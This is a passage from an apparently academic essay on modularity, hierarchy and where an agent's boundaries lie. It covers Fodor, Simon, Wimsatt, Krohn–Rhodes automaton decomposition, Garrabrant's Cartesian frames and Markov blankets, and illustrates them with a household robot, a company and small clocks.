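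Central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do, seemed to him entirely different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his argument in steps, which in shortened form are:

1. Central systems fix beliefs.
2. Fixing beliefs is isotropic (anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant) and Quinean (how well supported a belief is depends on features of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity).
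3. No encapsulated system can carry out a process like that.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore central systems are not modular.

Fodor thought that science succeeds when it can isolate simple subsystems that behave much the same on their own as they do within the whole system. He concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anyone will understand it.

The first step does little more than describe what central systems are for. The claim about isotropy and Quineanness rests on an analogy with science, where a fact of botany could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. But scientists can take centuries and consult large libraries, while a person deciding whether milk has gone off has only a few seconds. In *Too little and too latent*, the psychologist John Morton (1985) objected that he could not attribute to his own belief system the integrity that Fodor saw in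 his own. Many people will have held two conflicting beliefs for years without noticing. Still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument needs only the weaker claim that belief fixation is fairly global, which is hard to deny.

It is also hard to see how an encapsulated system could carry out a global process, because the two descriptions nearly contradict each other. However, a global process can be computationally feasible, because being able to consult any information doesn't require consulting all of it. The philosopher Richard Samuels made this point in 2005, against a different argument. The robot's planner, for example, might have access to a million memory entries and use an index to read fifty of them. Bounded search therefore weakens Fodor's pessimism somewhat, but it doesn't affect his conclusion about encapsulation.

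Bounded search can miss memories that are informative only in combination. Suppose the robot wants to know the position of the upstairs switch, and its index ranks memories by how informative each one is on its own. Neither the state of the lamp nor the position of the downstairs switch is informative alone, so the robot retrieves neither memory, although together they would settle the question. Bounded search also has trouble with Quinean features, because examining fifty entries tells the robot little about how simple a million are. The robot might instead keep a running estimate, which it could update without rereading every entry, but the estimate would be approximate.

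Most defenders of massive modularity, the view that the whole mind consists of modules, dispute the fourth step. The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes a system that cannot use any outside information from one that cannot use all of it. A planner that can look up any fifty entries, but no more, is encapsulated only in the second, weaker sense. If weak encapsulation is enough to make a system a module, central systems can be modular. But this redefines "module", and Fodor's conclusion about modules in his own sense still stands.

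The positive case for massive modularity is weaker than the reply to Fodor. Carruthers argues, much as Simon does in his story of the watchmakers, that complex systems can evolve only from parts that can change separately. Critics answer that evolution could not change the number of lungs without affecting the body's left-right symmetry, and that developmental constraints seem to prevent it from enlarging one brain area independently of the others. Carruthers also argues that thinking must be computationally feasible, and so must take place in systems that lack access to some information. Samuels's answer to this argument seems right. People who do well on one kind of high-level task also tend to do well on others, which suggests some general mechanism, although modules that share components could produce the same pattern.

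Massive modularity also has to explain how information reaches the right module without a general-purpose dispatcher. The psychologist Clark Barrett suggested that perceptual systems post their results in a common workspace, where each specialised system picks up whatever fits it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. This may solve the problem, but it puts a shared memory at the centre of the mind, and a shared memory is what disrupted the block structure of the robot's interaction matrix.

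Some of the disagreement may be verbal. Pietraszewski and Wertz argued in 2022 that defenders of massive modularity mean specialised mechanisms and their opponents mean encapsulated ones. Egeland replied in 2024 that many on both sides care about whether mechanisms deal with restricted subjects, which is a real question about the mind. What Fodor's argument implies for an engineer is similarly ambiguous, because encapsulation restricts what goes into a system, while an engineer replacing a part also needs to know how it affects everything else. A planner that reads the entire memory but outputs only a plan is not encapsulated, yet an engineer can still replace it. Predicting what the new planner will do is harder, because any entry in the memory might affect its plan.

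### Teams of AI agents

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about groups of AI agents, which are typically language models that can use software tools. It argues that developers concentrate too much on what individual models can do and therefore underestimate the abilities and risks of whole systems. It defines agency as the capacities to act towards an objective, to represent what actions lead to, and to adapt when those consequences change. In its view, interaction with people, other agents and the environment can give a group more of these capacities than its members have. The paper calls for a theory and describes possible mechanisms, so it gives little idea of how large the effect is.

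Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, also think that a team can exceed its members, but they want to find out which features of the design are responsible. They propose a measure called collaboration gain:

Γ = performance of the team ÷ best performance of a single agent with the same budget

If a team solves 60 per cent of a set of problems and a single agent solves 50 per cent with the same amount of computation, Γ is 1.2. Equal computation matters because a team may otherwise do better simply by using more. To test a feature of the team, such as who reports to whom, researchers first check whether changing it improves performance, and then whether Γ is greater than 1.

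This is more useful than general advice to look at the whole, but both checks have limits. Γ compares the entire team with a single agent, so it might have been 1.2 before the change too, and researchers need to measure it before and after. The first check discards any feature that does nothing by itself, even if it would help a great deal when combined with another. For ten features with two settings each, researchers could test the original team, every single change and every pair of changes with 56 teams, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination, but they would still miss any three changes that help only when made together.

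## Divisions found in a system and divisions chosen by an observer

Simon's matrix, Zwick's projections and the tests on teams of AI agents all need an initial list of elements. Depending on the case, either the system's construction or the investigator determines what goes on the list and where one element ends and the next begins.

A partition labels each element of a system, with one label for each block. A partition is given if its labels come from the system's construction or physical layout. For example, each routine in the household robot's software is stored in some source file and runs on some chip, and anyone can look these up, whatever their purpose. A partition is chosen if an observer assigns the labels to suit a purpose. A safety inspector might sort the same routines by whether they could injure a child, while an inspector concerned about privacy would sort them differently.

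Even when a system's partitions are given, someone may have to choose between them. The robot has at least two, by file and by chip, and an engineer has to pick one. Conversely, an observer who chooses a rule for dividing a system does not choose the result. An investigator who uses the rates of exchange between a building's cubicles to find its rooms chooses what to measure and how small ε should be, so the division counts as chosen. But the rates then determine which cubicles go together, and in that building they give the same division as the walls.

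### Files, brain regions, layers and departments

A programmer who moves the robot's emergency stop from one source file to another changes a given partition. In most programming languages the robot will behave as before, so the boundary between the files cannot explain anything the robot does. Parnas noted that his two designs, with their different modules, could produce the same running program. Files matter more for other questions, such as which programmers will interfere with each other's work. They are also a clue to how the program works, if the programmers kept related routines together.

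Brain regions are found in the brain in a weaker sense, because anatomists have to choose which physical difference to use. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map divided the cortex by the arrangement of its cells. The border of the main visual area is sharp, but elsewhere one arrangement changes gradually into the next, and anatomists have drawn the borders in different places.

Simon gave a reason to be careful even with sharp borders. Biologists identify the parts of a cell by where they are, much as people find the raisins in a cake. This usually works because things that interact strongly tend to be close together. But nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so a patch of cortex may interact less with its neighbour than with a patch on the other side of the head.

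*Parts as proxies* (2014) accepts that several functions may overlap in one part of an organism, but argues that organisms with more types of part should generally have more functions. If so, a biologist can compare the complexity of two animals by counting their types of visible part, without knowing what each part does.

The layers of an artificial neural network are given, since the designer fixes them before training. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. Suppose one layer doubles a number and the next triples it. If the two operations are swapped, the network still multiplies by six. The boundary between the layers is fixed, but an observer cannot tell from the network's overall behaviour which operation each layer performs. Real networks include nonlinear steps, which rule out many such swaps but not all.

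A company's working groups can differ from its official departments. Simon remarked that the formal hierarchy of bosses and subordinates exists only on paper, because people in a real organisation have many relations besides authority. He suggested finding the working groups by charting who talks to whom. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal work in sales, and Dev, Eve and Fay work in engineering. Ann, Dev and Eve look after one product, and Ben, Cal and Fay look after another. Each pair of people on the same product exchanges 20 messages a week, and every other pair exchanges 2, for a weekly total of 138.

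| Division | Messages within groups | Share |
|--|--|--|
| Departments | 48 | 35% |
| Product teams | 120 | 87% |
| Random split into two threes, on average | 55 | 40% |

A division that already exists in a system can explain one thing well and another not at all. The company's departments predict who talks to whom slightly less well than a random split does, but they better predict who will lose a job if the sales budget shrinks.

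The product teams show that a chosen partition need not be arbitrary. No contract in this company mentions them, and the observer chose to count messages, but anyone else who counts messages will find the same two groups. The groups also help predict things the observer did not count, such as who will hear first that a product has a fault.

Observers with different purposes can also pick out different parts of one object without inventing any of them. The philosopher Barry Smith points out that people who refer to John do not think of the cells in his arm, but his dermatologist has to. In an example from *Levels of sciences and theories*, the anatomist Camillo Golgi would have listed a nerve cell's visible structures, while Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out how nerve impulses travel, would have listed membranes, conductances and voltage gradients. Everything on both lists exists,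 but only the second is much use for calculating how fast an impulse travels.

### Boundaries that do not coincide

In *Complexity and Organization*, Wimsatt noted that different sciences have different criteria for what counts as a part, so each divides the same object in its own way. He called an object descriptively simple if the resulting boundaries coincide, and descriptively complex if they do not. His diagram, reprinted in Winther's *Parts and theories in compositional biology*, contrasts a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Mapping the granite by chemical composition gives much the same grains as mapping it by density, but an anatomist and a developmental biologist draw boundaries in the fly that cut across each other.

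*The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt, 1994) added an intermediate case, in which the parts that one science studies are whole systems for another. Cells and molecules are related this way. This case causes few problems, because everyone can agree on what is made of what. Overlapping parts cause more. In the company, departments aren't made up of product teams, or product teams of departments. The largest groups that both divisions keep together are {Ann}, {Ben, Cal}, {Dev, Eve} and {Fay}, and the smallest whole that both divide up completely is the company.

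Wimsatt thought that much of what lies between atoms and organisms is like this. Anatomical features and physiological processes do not consist of one another, although both depend on the same molecules and belong to the same animal. An organism can therefore consist entirely of its material parts even if nobody can arrange its intermediate parts in a single order from small to large.

Wimsatt's other kind of complexity concerns causes. A system is interactionally complex if the parts or variables of one division strongly affect those of another, so that solving a problem takes information from more than one division. In the company, cutting the engineering department's budget delays both products.

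Something similar can happen in the household robot. Suppose the perception program and the planner exchange no data but share a chip. When processing the camera's images overheats the chip, the chip slows down to prevent damage, and the planner finishes its plans too late. A diagram of the software would show no link between the two programs, because the influence passes through the hardware. An engineer who relied on the diagram might install a more demanding perception program without expecting it to slow the planner.

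Descriptive and interactional complexity can occur separately. Granite has boundaries that coincide, but its quartz expands more than the adjacent feldspar when heated, so predicting whether a paving stone will crack in a fire requires combining its thermal and mechanical properties. Wimsatt accepted that a system can be simple for some purposes and complex for others. This seems right, and it makes his second definition easier to apply. He gave no general way to compare the strengths of influences that sciences measure in different units, but an engineer can measure how much a hot chip delays the planner.

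A division can also answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives an example from genetics. Half of a population carries only versions A and B of two genes, and the other half carries only a and b. The genes lie on different chromosomes, and the animals mate at random. A biologist who treats each gene separately correctly predicts that, after one round of mating, half the animals have one A and one a.

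The same method predicts that a quarter of the offspring's eggs and sperm will carry A together with b, but the true proportion is an eighth. It rises to three sixteenths in the next generation and continues towards a quarter, because A and B start out in the same animals and reproduction separates them only gradually. A division into separate genes omits the fact that the two genes, though not physically joined, have travelled in the same egg or sperm. Wimsatt concluded that biologists need divisions into genes, chromosomes, eggs and sperm, and whole sets of genes, in different combinations for different problems.

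### Detecting a part in several ways

Several divisions of one object can be correct, but some supposed parts do not exist. Wimsatt proposed a test for whether something is real, which he called robustness. People have better reason to believe in a thing if they can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Suppose each of three methods has a one-in-five chance of indicating a part that is not there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.2³ = 0.008. The test never gives certainty, but the chance of error falls quickly as the number of methods grows.

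The mesosome, a structure that biologists saw in bacteria under electron microscopes and took for a new organelle (a working part of the cell), failed the test. It appeared under several methods of preparation, but its size and number varied with the method in ways that made little sense for an organelle. By the mid-1980s, researchers largely knew how to produce or avoid mesosomes, and they had strong evidence that mesosomes were folds in the cell membrane caused by the preparation.

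Philosophers and historians disagree about what decided the matter. Nicolas Rasmussen emphasised that researchers relied on theory about how an organelle ought to behave. Sylvia Culp replied that evidence for a natural structure had stopped accumulating while evidence for an artefact kept growing. Wimsatt granted Rasmussen's point about theory but still considered the case a failure of robustness.

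Methods can also seem independent when they are not. Wimsatt's example is intelligence testing, where designers of new tests used agreement with older tests as a reason for including a question. Agreement between new and old tests therefore adds little evidence that either measures something real.

A robot looking for its own modules would be especially prone to this error. It could record the traffic between its routines, switch routines off one at a time, and compare the faults it has had. But if it keeps all three records in the same faulty memory, they may agree even though they are all wrong. An outside engineer with separate instruments would not have this problem.

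A system can also have more than one robust division. The company's departments show up in its contracts, payroll and office plan, while its product teams show up in messages, meetings and who covers for whom during an illness. Both divisions are robust, and the choice between them depends on what someone wants to know.

### Clocks that divide and clocks that do not

An automaton is a system with a list of possible states and a rule that fixes the next state from the present state and any input. Small automata are useful here because one can check every possible way of dividing them. These divisions are of the automaton's states and need not correspond to physical parts.

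Take a clock with six states, numbered 0 to 5, that moves on by one at each tick and goes from 5 back to 0. It consists of a single metal disc with six positions, so there are no smaller counters inside to find. Now paint two rings of colour on the disc:

| State | Outer ring | Inner ring |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | black | red |
| 1 | white | green |
| 2 | black | blue |
| 3 | white | red |
| 4 | black | green |
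| 5 | white | blue |

At each tick the outer colour switches between black and white, and the inner colour moves one step through the cycle red, green, blue. Neither change depends on the other colour, so the outer ring works as a two-state counter and the inner ring as a three-state counter. Because all six pairs of colours are different, the two counters together determine the position of the disc. The clock is therefore equivalent to two counters running side by side, although no piece of it is either counter and the paint has no effect on how it moves.

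Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns worked out the general condition in the 1960s. A partition of an automaton's states has the substitution property if, given the same input, any two states in the same block move to states that also share a block. Anyone who knows the present block and the input can predict the next block, so the blocks behave like the states of a smaller automaton. An automaton is equivalent to two smaller ones running side by side exactly when it has two such partitions and no block of one shares more than one state with any block of the other. Neither partition may put all the states in one block or give every state its own. For the six-state clock, the two partitions are {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5}.

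A four-state clock does not divide in this way. Two independent two-state counters both return to their starting states after two ticks, so together they can never run through four states. The condition also rules it out. If two neighbouring states such as 0 and 1 share a block, then 1 and 2 must share one too, and so must 2 and 3, which puts all four states in the same block. That leaves only the partition {0, 2}, {1, 3}, and two partitions are needed for parts to run side by side.

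However, one partition with the substitution property is enough for a cascade, in which one component drives another. Let a change at every tick, and let b change only when a is 1 just before the tick:

| State | a | b |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

This is counting in binary, with a as the last digit and b as the one before it. Someone can predict a without knowing b, but not b without knowing a. If b sticks, a keeps changing as before, but if a sticks at 0, b stops as well. An engineer building the clock from two such components could therefore change b without checking a, but would have to check b after changing a.

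A five-state clock has neither kind of division, because 5 is prime and putting any two of its states in the same block therefore forces all five into it.

The six-state clock also has cascades. In one, a again changes at every tick and b counts the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, so b moves on only when a is 1. Here a drives b, whereas in the painted disc neither ring affects the other. Both descriptions are exact, so whether one part influences another can depend on how an observer divides the system. This will matter for attempts to divide an agent into subagents. Similarly, Abramsky (2016) argues in *Information, Processes and Games* that it makes sense to speak of information increasing only relative to a subsystem, since the total is presumably constant.

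An exact division may also not help someone change the system. If the clock consisted of two counters, an engineer could replace the three-state counter with a five-state one and get a ten-state clock. Because the clock is a single disc, its owner has to cut a new one to make the same change. The painted rings fully explain how the disc moves, but neither ring is a module, because nobody can replace it on its own.

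### Every finite automaton as a cascade

A five-state clock cannot be split further, but many more complicated automata can. Krohn and Rhodes (1965) proved in *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* that every finite automaton can be rebuilt as a cascade of two kinds of simple component. In a reset component, each input either leaves the state alone or sets it to a particular value, like the on and off buttons of a machine. In a permutation component, each input rearranges the states without merging any of them, as a tick does in a clock.

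The rearrangements in a permutation component need only form a simple group, which is roughly to groups what a prime is to numbers. Clocks with two, three or five states qualify, but not those with four or six. Krohn and Rhodes also showed that simple groups are irreducible, meaning that a cascade can reproduce one only if some component already contains it. Any cascade that reproduces the five-state clock must therefore include a component that can cycle through five states.

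The robot needs only a reset component to remember whether the front door has opened since midnight, but it needs a two-state counter to remember whether the door has opened an odd number of times. Maler and Pnueli's *On the Cascaded Decomposition of Automata* gives the general rule that resets are enough for any automaton that does not count in this cyclic way.

Ésik's *A Proof of the Krohn-Rhodes Decomposition Theorem* states that each automaton is a homomorphic image of a subautomaton of a cascade, not necessarily a cascade itself. The cascade may have extra states that are not needed to reproduce the original automaton, and several of its states may stand for a single original state.

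An automaton can also have more than one cascade. In the four-state clock, b could just as well change when a is 0, which would swap the values of b in states 1 and 3. For larger automata, different procedures can produce cascades of different shapes. *Algebraic hierarchical decomposition of finite state automata* compares two procedures, one of them the holonomy method, by how many levels their cascades have. Diekert, Kufleitner and Steinberg (2011) give a third procedure in *The Krohn-Rhodes Theorem and Local Divisors* and report that its cascades are nearly as small as those of the holonomy method.

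The cascade can also be enormous, because for some families of automata the number of states in even the smallest cascade grows exponentially with the number in the original. The original may itself be too large to divide. A robot with one gigabyte of memory is a finite automaton with about 2 to the power of 8 billion states, so nobody could write out its table of states.

The components of a cascade need not match any physical parts, as the painted disc showed. The theorem holds for every finite automaton, however tangled its program, so the fact that it holds for the household robot is no evidence that the robot has modules.

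### Whether hierarchy is in the world or in the observer

Simon left open whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it appears hierarchic because people miss its non-hierarchic aspects. Based on his argument about evolution, he thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

Simon's own evidence for the second answer came from drawing. Someone who draws a face usually starts with the outline, then adds the eyes, nose and mouth, then details such as eyelashes. Simon inferred that people remember a face as a topical outline. Such an outline has no place for relations between details of different features, such as the distance from an eyelid to the corner of the mouth. Untrained people tend to lose these relations when they draw, while trained artists preserve them. Methods of analysis can have the same bias. A search that starts with pairs misses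 the staircase lamp, and many clustering programs return clusters even if the data have none.

Wimsatt thinks levels of organisation are real because people can detect them in many independent ways and because small changes at a lower level usually have little effect on what happens at a higher one. For instance, most genetic changes have no readily visible effect, and offspring resemble their parents although almost every one has a new combination of genes. That stability does not depend on how anyone describes the system. However, he did not think that everything is hierarchic, and he expected neat levels to break down into overlapping divisions like those of the fruit fly as systems become more complex.

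The length of a description offers another argument for realism. Simon printed a square of 64 letters in which some blocks repeat, and showed that 35 symbols were enough to describe it. An observer chooses the blocks, but cannot describe an arbitrary square of letters as briefly.

Winther's answer is closer to pragmatism. Each discipline has what he calls a partitioning frame, which determines whether its parts are structures, processes, mechanisms or functions. Comparative anatomists typically treat the skeleton and the muscles as separate systems, while biologists who study running treat the bones and muscles of a leg as one unit. For Winther, the kinds of parts a discipline recognises, and the levels at which it finds them, exist because of these frames. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* reports that no general definition of levels is widely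 accepted and that some authors doubt whether the notion is useful. A pragmatist would expect this if levels reflect the purposes of different scientists, but a realist could also expect it if organisms, cells and ecosystems are organised in different ways.

The pragmatist seems right that the frame determines which kinds of part a science looks for, since nothing about a leg requires anyone to study running. But the frame does not guarantee that such parts exist. Nobody can paint a five-state disc in two colours so that each colour always determines the next, however useful a two-state counter would be. It therefore seems too strong to say that a frame creates parts, although it does determine which of them a scientist will notice.

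The lamp and the fruit fly show that people can recognise some structures that do not form a neat hierarchy, so the second answer to Simon's question is also incomplete. But nobody knows how many such structures have gone unnoticed. An agent that describes itself faces the same uncertainty. If the robot stores its self-model as an outline that lists its units, the routines in each unit and the variables in each routine, the outline will have no place for the heat that links its perception program to its planner.

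## Drawing the line between an agent, its parts and its environment

A self-model must also specify where the robot ends. The charging dock is a separate box on the wall, but the robot may control when the dock switches on, and the planner might run on a server in another city. Looking for parts that interact strongly is not enough to find the boundary, because a group of such parts need not choose anything, as with the water molecules in a raindrop.

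Many theories of agents start by assuming a boundary between the agent and its environment. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, for example, sorts everything into actions, observations, internal states and states of the environment, and then considers which of these an agent might value. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant objected that traditional models treat the agent and the environment as primitives with a simple, stable exchange of inputs and outputs, and that they allow only one way of dividing the world into variables. His theory lets people draw the line in different places and work out how the results are related.

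### Acts, circumstances and worlds

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of acts, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and a state. If W is the set of possible worlds, the function is

· : A × E → W

A frame is easiest to read as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing a route. Each number in the table stands for a possible world and measures how much she likes it.

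| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|--|--|--|--|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The frame is Cartesian because the agent is separate from the environment and can freely choose any row. In this way, the driver is like Alexei playing his video game. But the worlds in the table can include the driver's body and car, and other frames can divide the same worlds differently.

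The definition does not require the rows to belong to something people would normally call an agent. Swapping the rows and columns produces another frame, in which the weather is the agent, with rain, cloud and sun as its options, and the driver is its environment. The boundary is therefore a choice made within the theory, much like a chosen partition, and the theory does not settle whether the weather really is an agent.

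The theory does provide rules for comparing frames. If two acts lead to the same world in every state, one row is enough for both, and the same goes for identical columns. Garrabrant and his co-authors treat two frames as equivalent if they match once all such duplicates are removed.

How many acts and states remain depends on how finely the worlds are described. In another of their examples, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the kitchen has either an orange or an apple, with or without chocolate:

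| | Orange | Apple | Orange and chocolate | Apple and chocolate |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Do not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

All four columns differ. But suppose we describe each world only by how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The columns become (2, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 2), so only two of them are needed. The environment in the same kitchen therefore has four states under the first description and two under the second.

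### Giving up options and sharing a decision

If the driver commits to staying off the country road, her new frame has the same columns but lacks the bottom row. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation "committing", and they call the driver with two options an additive subagent of the driver with three. "Subagent" here covers the same agent with fewer options, as well as an agent that is part of another.

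Committing is a very simple form of self-modification, as when the household robot permanently disables its top speed. A frame gives little help in deciding whether to commit, because losing a row can never improve the best available result in any column. People usually gain from commitments because others respond to them, as when a shop attracts customers by promising refunds. A frame contains no probabilities, so it cannot represent this as a change in which columns are likely. Garrabrant and his co-authors list adding probabilities as future work.

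Being a member of a team is different. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup, its planner picks a room, and a separate controller picks a speed. The floor may be dry or wet. The letters stand for eight different worlds:

| Robot | Dry | Wet |
|--|--|--|
| Kitchen, slow | a | b |
| Kitchen, fast | c | d |
| Hall, slow | e | f |
| Hall, fast | g | h |

From the planner's point of view, the speed is one more circumstance that it does not control:

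| Planner | Slow, dry | Slow, wet | Fast, dry | Fast, wet |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Kitchen | a | b | c | d |
| Hall | e | f | g | h |

The eight worlds are the same, but the speed has moved from the rows to the columns. This operation is called externalizing, and the planner is a multiplicative subagent of the robot, so named because the robot's acts are the product of two sets of choices, {kitchen, hall} × {slow, fast}. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative ones as having "less refined options". The planner can still send the robot to either room, but it cannot choose the robot's speed.

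The general definition of externalizing also allows a controller that sets a different speed for each room. It partitions the robot's acts into blocks, here one for each room. The planner picks a block, and the controller has a rule that picks one act from every block, such as "slow in the kitchen, fast in the hall". There are 2 × 2 = 4 such rules, so with two states of the floor the planner's frame has eight columns instead of four. The four-column frame describes a controller that sets the same speed in either room. The planner is a multiplicative subagent in both versions, so an engineer has to check the wiring to see which one describes the robot.

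Each operation has a counterpart for the environment. Assuming removes columns. For example, if the driver assumes that it will not rain, the seaside road is never worse than the highway. Internalizing moves part of the environment into the agent, such as when the robot gains control of a machine that dries the floor.

### The decomposition theorem

One definition of a subagent covers both committing and joining a team. Frame C is a subagent of frame D if some third frame Z has D's acts as its worlds, and playing out Z and then D gives C, apart from duplicates. Z describes how the subagent's choice, perhaps together with other influences, determines what the larger agent does.

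For the driver, Z has two rows and one column. Choosing the seaside road or the highway makes the original driver take that road, and the country road does not appear in Z. For the planner, Z has two rows and two columns and contains all four of the robot's acts. A subagent is additive if some suitable Z has only one column, and multiplicative if some suitable Z includes every act of the larger agent.

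Some subagents are neither. Suppose a safety rule keeps the robot slow in the kitchen, whatever speed the controller selects. Z is then:

| | Controller selects slow | Controller selects fast |
|--|--|--|
| Planner picks kitchen | kitchen, slow | kitchen, slow |
| Planner picks hall | hall, slow | hall, fast |

This table has two columns and leaves out one of the robot's original acts, going fast in the kitchen. The decomposition theorem, which covers such cases, states that C is a subagent of D exactly when there is a frame M such that C is a multiplicative subagent of M and M is an additive subagent of D.

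The proof constructs M by deleting from D every act that does not appear in Z. M has the same columns as D and some of its rows, so it is an additive subagent of D. Every remaining act appears in Z, so C is a multiplicative subagent of M. Conversely, additive and multiplicative subagents both satisfy the general definition, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, so C is a subagent of D. For the robot, the theorem amounts to first giving up fast travel in the kitchen and then splitting the remaining choices between the planner and the controller.

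There is good reason to put precommitment and being a component under one relation, because in both cases the subagent's choice helps determine what the larger agent does, and every other case combines the two. But calling both "subagents" can mislead someone who wants to repair a machine. An engineer can remove the speed controller, but the driver who avoids country roads is not a component of the driver who might use them. Frames also leave out the goals of the planner and the controller, so they do not show whether the two would ever conflict.

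### Alice, Bob and the cake

An example of Garrabrant's shows how far the relation can depart from the ordinary idea of a part. Alice and Bob are going to have either cake or pie. Alice may choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. In her frame, Bob belongs to the environment:

| Alice | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|--|--|--|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
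| Let Bob decide | cake | pie |

The two of them can also be treated as a single agent. Their discussion is then internal to the agent, and nothing outside affects the result:

| Alice and Bob together | Outcome |
|--|--|
| Choose cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie |

Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the pair, as expected of a team member. Her own table can serve as Z because its entries are exactly the pair's two acts.

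Suppose Alice commits to not letting Bob decide. Her table loses its last row, which leaves two identical columns. Removing the duplicate makes her table the same as the pair's, so the pair is an additive subagent of Alice. Alice and the pair are subagents of each other, but their original frames are not equivalent, because Alice's has three different rows and the pair's has two.

Bob is a subagent of the pair, but the pair is not a subagent of Bob, because it can guarantee cake and he cannot. The pair is in turn a subagent of Alice. Since a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, Bob is also a subagent of Alice, even though nobody would call him a part of her.

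The relation is therefore closer to a comparison of what agents can bring about than to a list of their parts. Alice can get either dessert without help, so treating her and Bob as one agent adds nothing to what she can achieve. This may be the comparison that matters for a group deciding how to divide up its choices, but a robot needs other information to work out which of its components it can replace.

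### Markov blankets

Other researchers have tried to find the boundary of an agent in facts about how things influence each other. One popular candidate is a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

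The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used Markov blankets to represent the boundaries of agents. For the robot, the blanket might consist of the camera image and the motor commands, with the planner and the memory inside it and the house outside.

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski (2023) presents an objection, credited to Sam Eisenstat, to treating an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket. Suppose the model of the world is a network of physical variables, each describing a small region at a particular time. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables. Such a set can mark the boundary of an agent that stands still or moves along a predictable path, but most agents react to what happens around them, so their paths can vary.

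If the robot turns left or right at a junction depending on where it hears a bell, no fixed set of regions will always contain the robot and nothing else. A set with only the left corridor misses the robot whenever it turns right, and a set with both corridors always includes some empty carpet. Observing which way the robot turns does not help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability model, before the value of any particular variable is known. A modeller could instead include a variable for the robot's state, wherever the robot is, but that would mean identifying the robot without using a blanket.

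John Wentworth replied that this argument applies only to blankets made from a network's original variables. The general definition allows any random variable, including one that depends on the physical state of the world in a complicated way. For instance, the temperature of the robot's outer shell is well defined even though the shell moves. Demski accepted the point and added a note that his argument had wrongly assumed a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. He also observed that someone can know that conditions at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

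The reply preserves Markov blankets but may lose the distinction between an agent's inputs and outputs. In a causal network, an investigator can ask which signals enter an agent and which leave it, but an arbitrary statistical variable need not have causes and effects of this kind. Demski had been responding mainly to Andrew Critch, who proposed in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* to define boundaries as directed Markov blankets. Demski understood Critch to want a definition that let him speak of inputs and outputs. One commenter suggested deriving a simpler causal model from the physical one, so that each intervention in the simpler model corresponds to interventions in the physical one. This might restore inputs and outputs, but someone would still have to find the right simpler model.

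Memory causes a separate difficulty. Suppose the robot saw its owner put the keys in a drawer this morning and is now looking at the sofa. Its memory still holds information about the drawer, but its present camera image and motor commands do not. The present state of this supposed blanket therefore does not separate the inside from the outside. A full record of past images and commands would separate them, provided that nothing else had passed between the robot and the house and that the two were independent to begin with. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time, whereas a robot and its house affect each other repeatedly over time.

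Also, every variable in a network has a blanket, so having one does not make something an agent. At best, a blanket marks the edge of something an investigator already has another reason to consider an agent.

### Patterns that hold together over time

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) identified another problem with blankets as Friston had formulated them. They pick out structures at each moment but do not always show which later structure continues which earlier one. This matters when similar things collide or merge. Biehl instead looked for patterns that extend through space and time, in systems that change step by step according to fixed probabilities.

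His basic idea is that each part of an entity makes the rest more probable, much as half an organism is far rarer than a whole one. For a given way of dividing a pattern, he compared the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of its parts:

integration = log₂ [P(whole pattern) ÷ product of P(parts)]

A pattern counts as an entity if its integration is above zero for every possible division. Suppose nobody touches a light switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The pattern "off now and off in a minute" has probability 1/2, and each half also has probability 1/2, so the integration is log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. Two such switches, if independent, do not form a larger entity. The chance that both stay off is 1/4, the product of their separate chances, so dividing the pattern into the two switches gives 0 bits.

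The staircase lamp and its two switches form an entity, with 1 bit for every way of dividing them, so the measure can find relations that studying the parts in pairs would miss. But the lamp is clearly not an agent, and Biehl made the same point about soap bubbles. He then defined perception and action for entities, and left the pursuit of goals for later work.

Computing the measure also requires a list of variables and their probabilities in advance, and the amount of computation grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. Biehl considered the calculation infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

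### Testing whether a system would adapt

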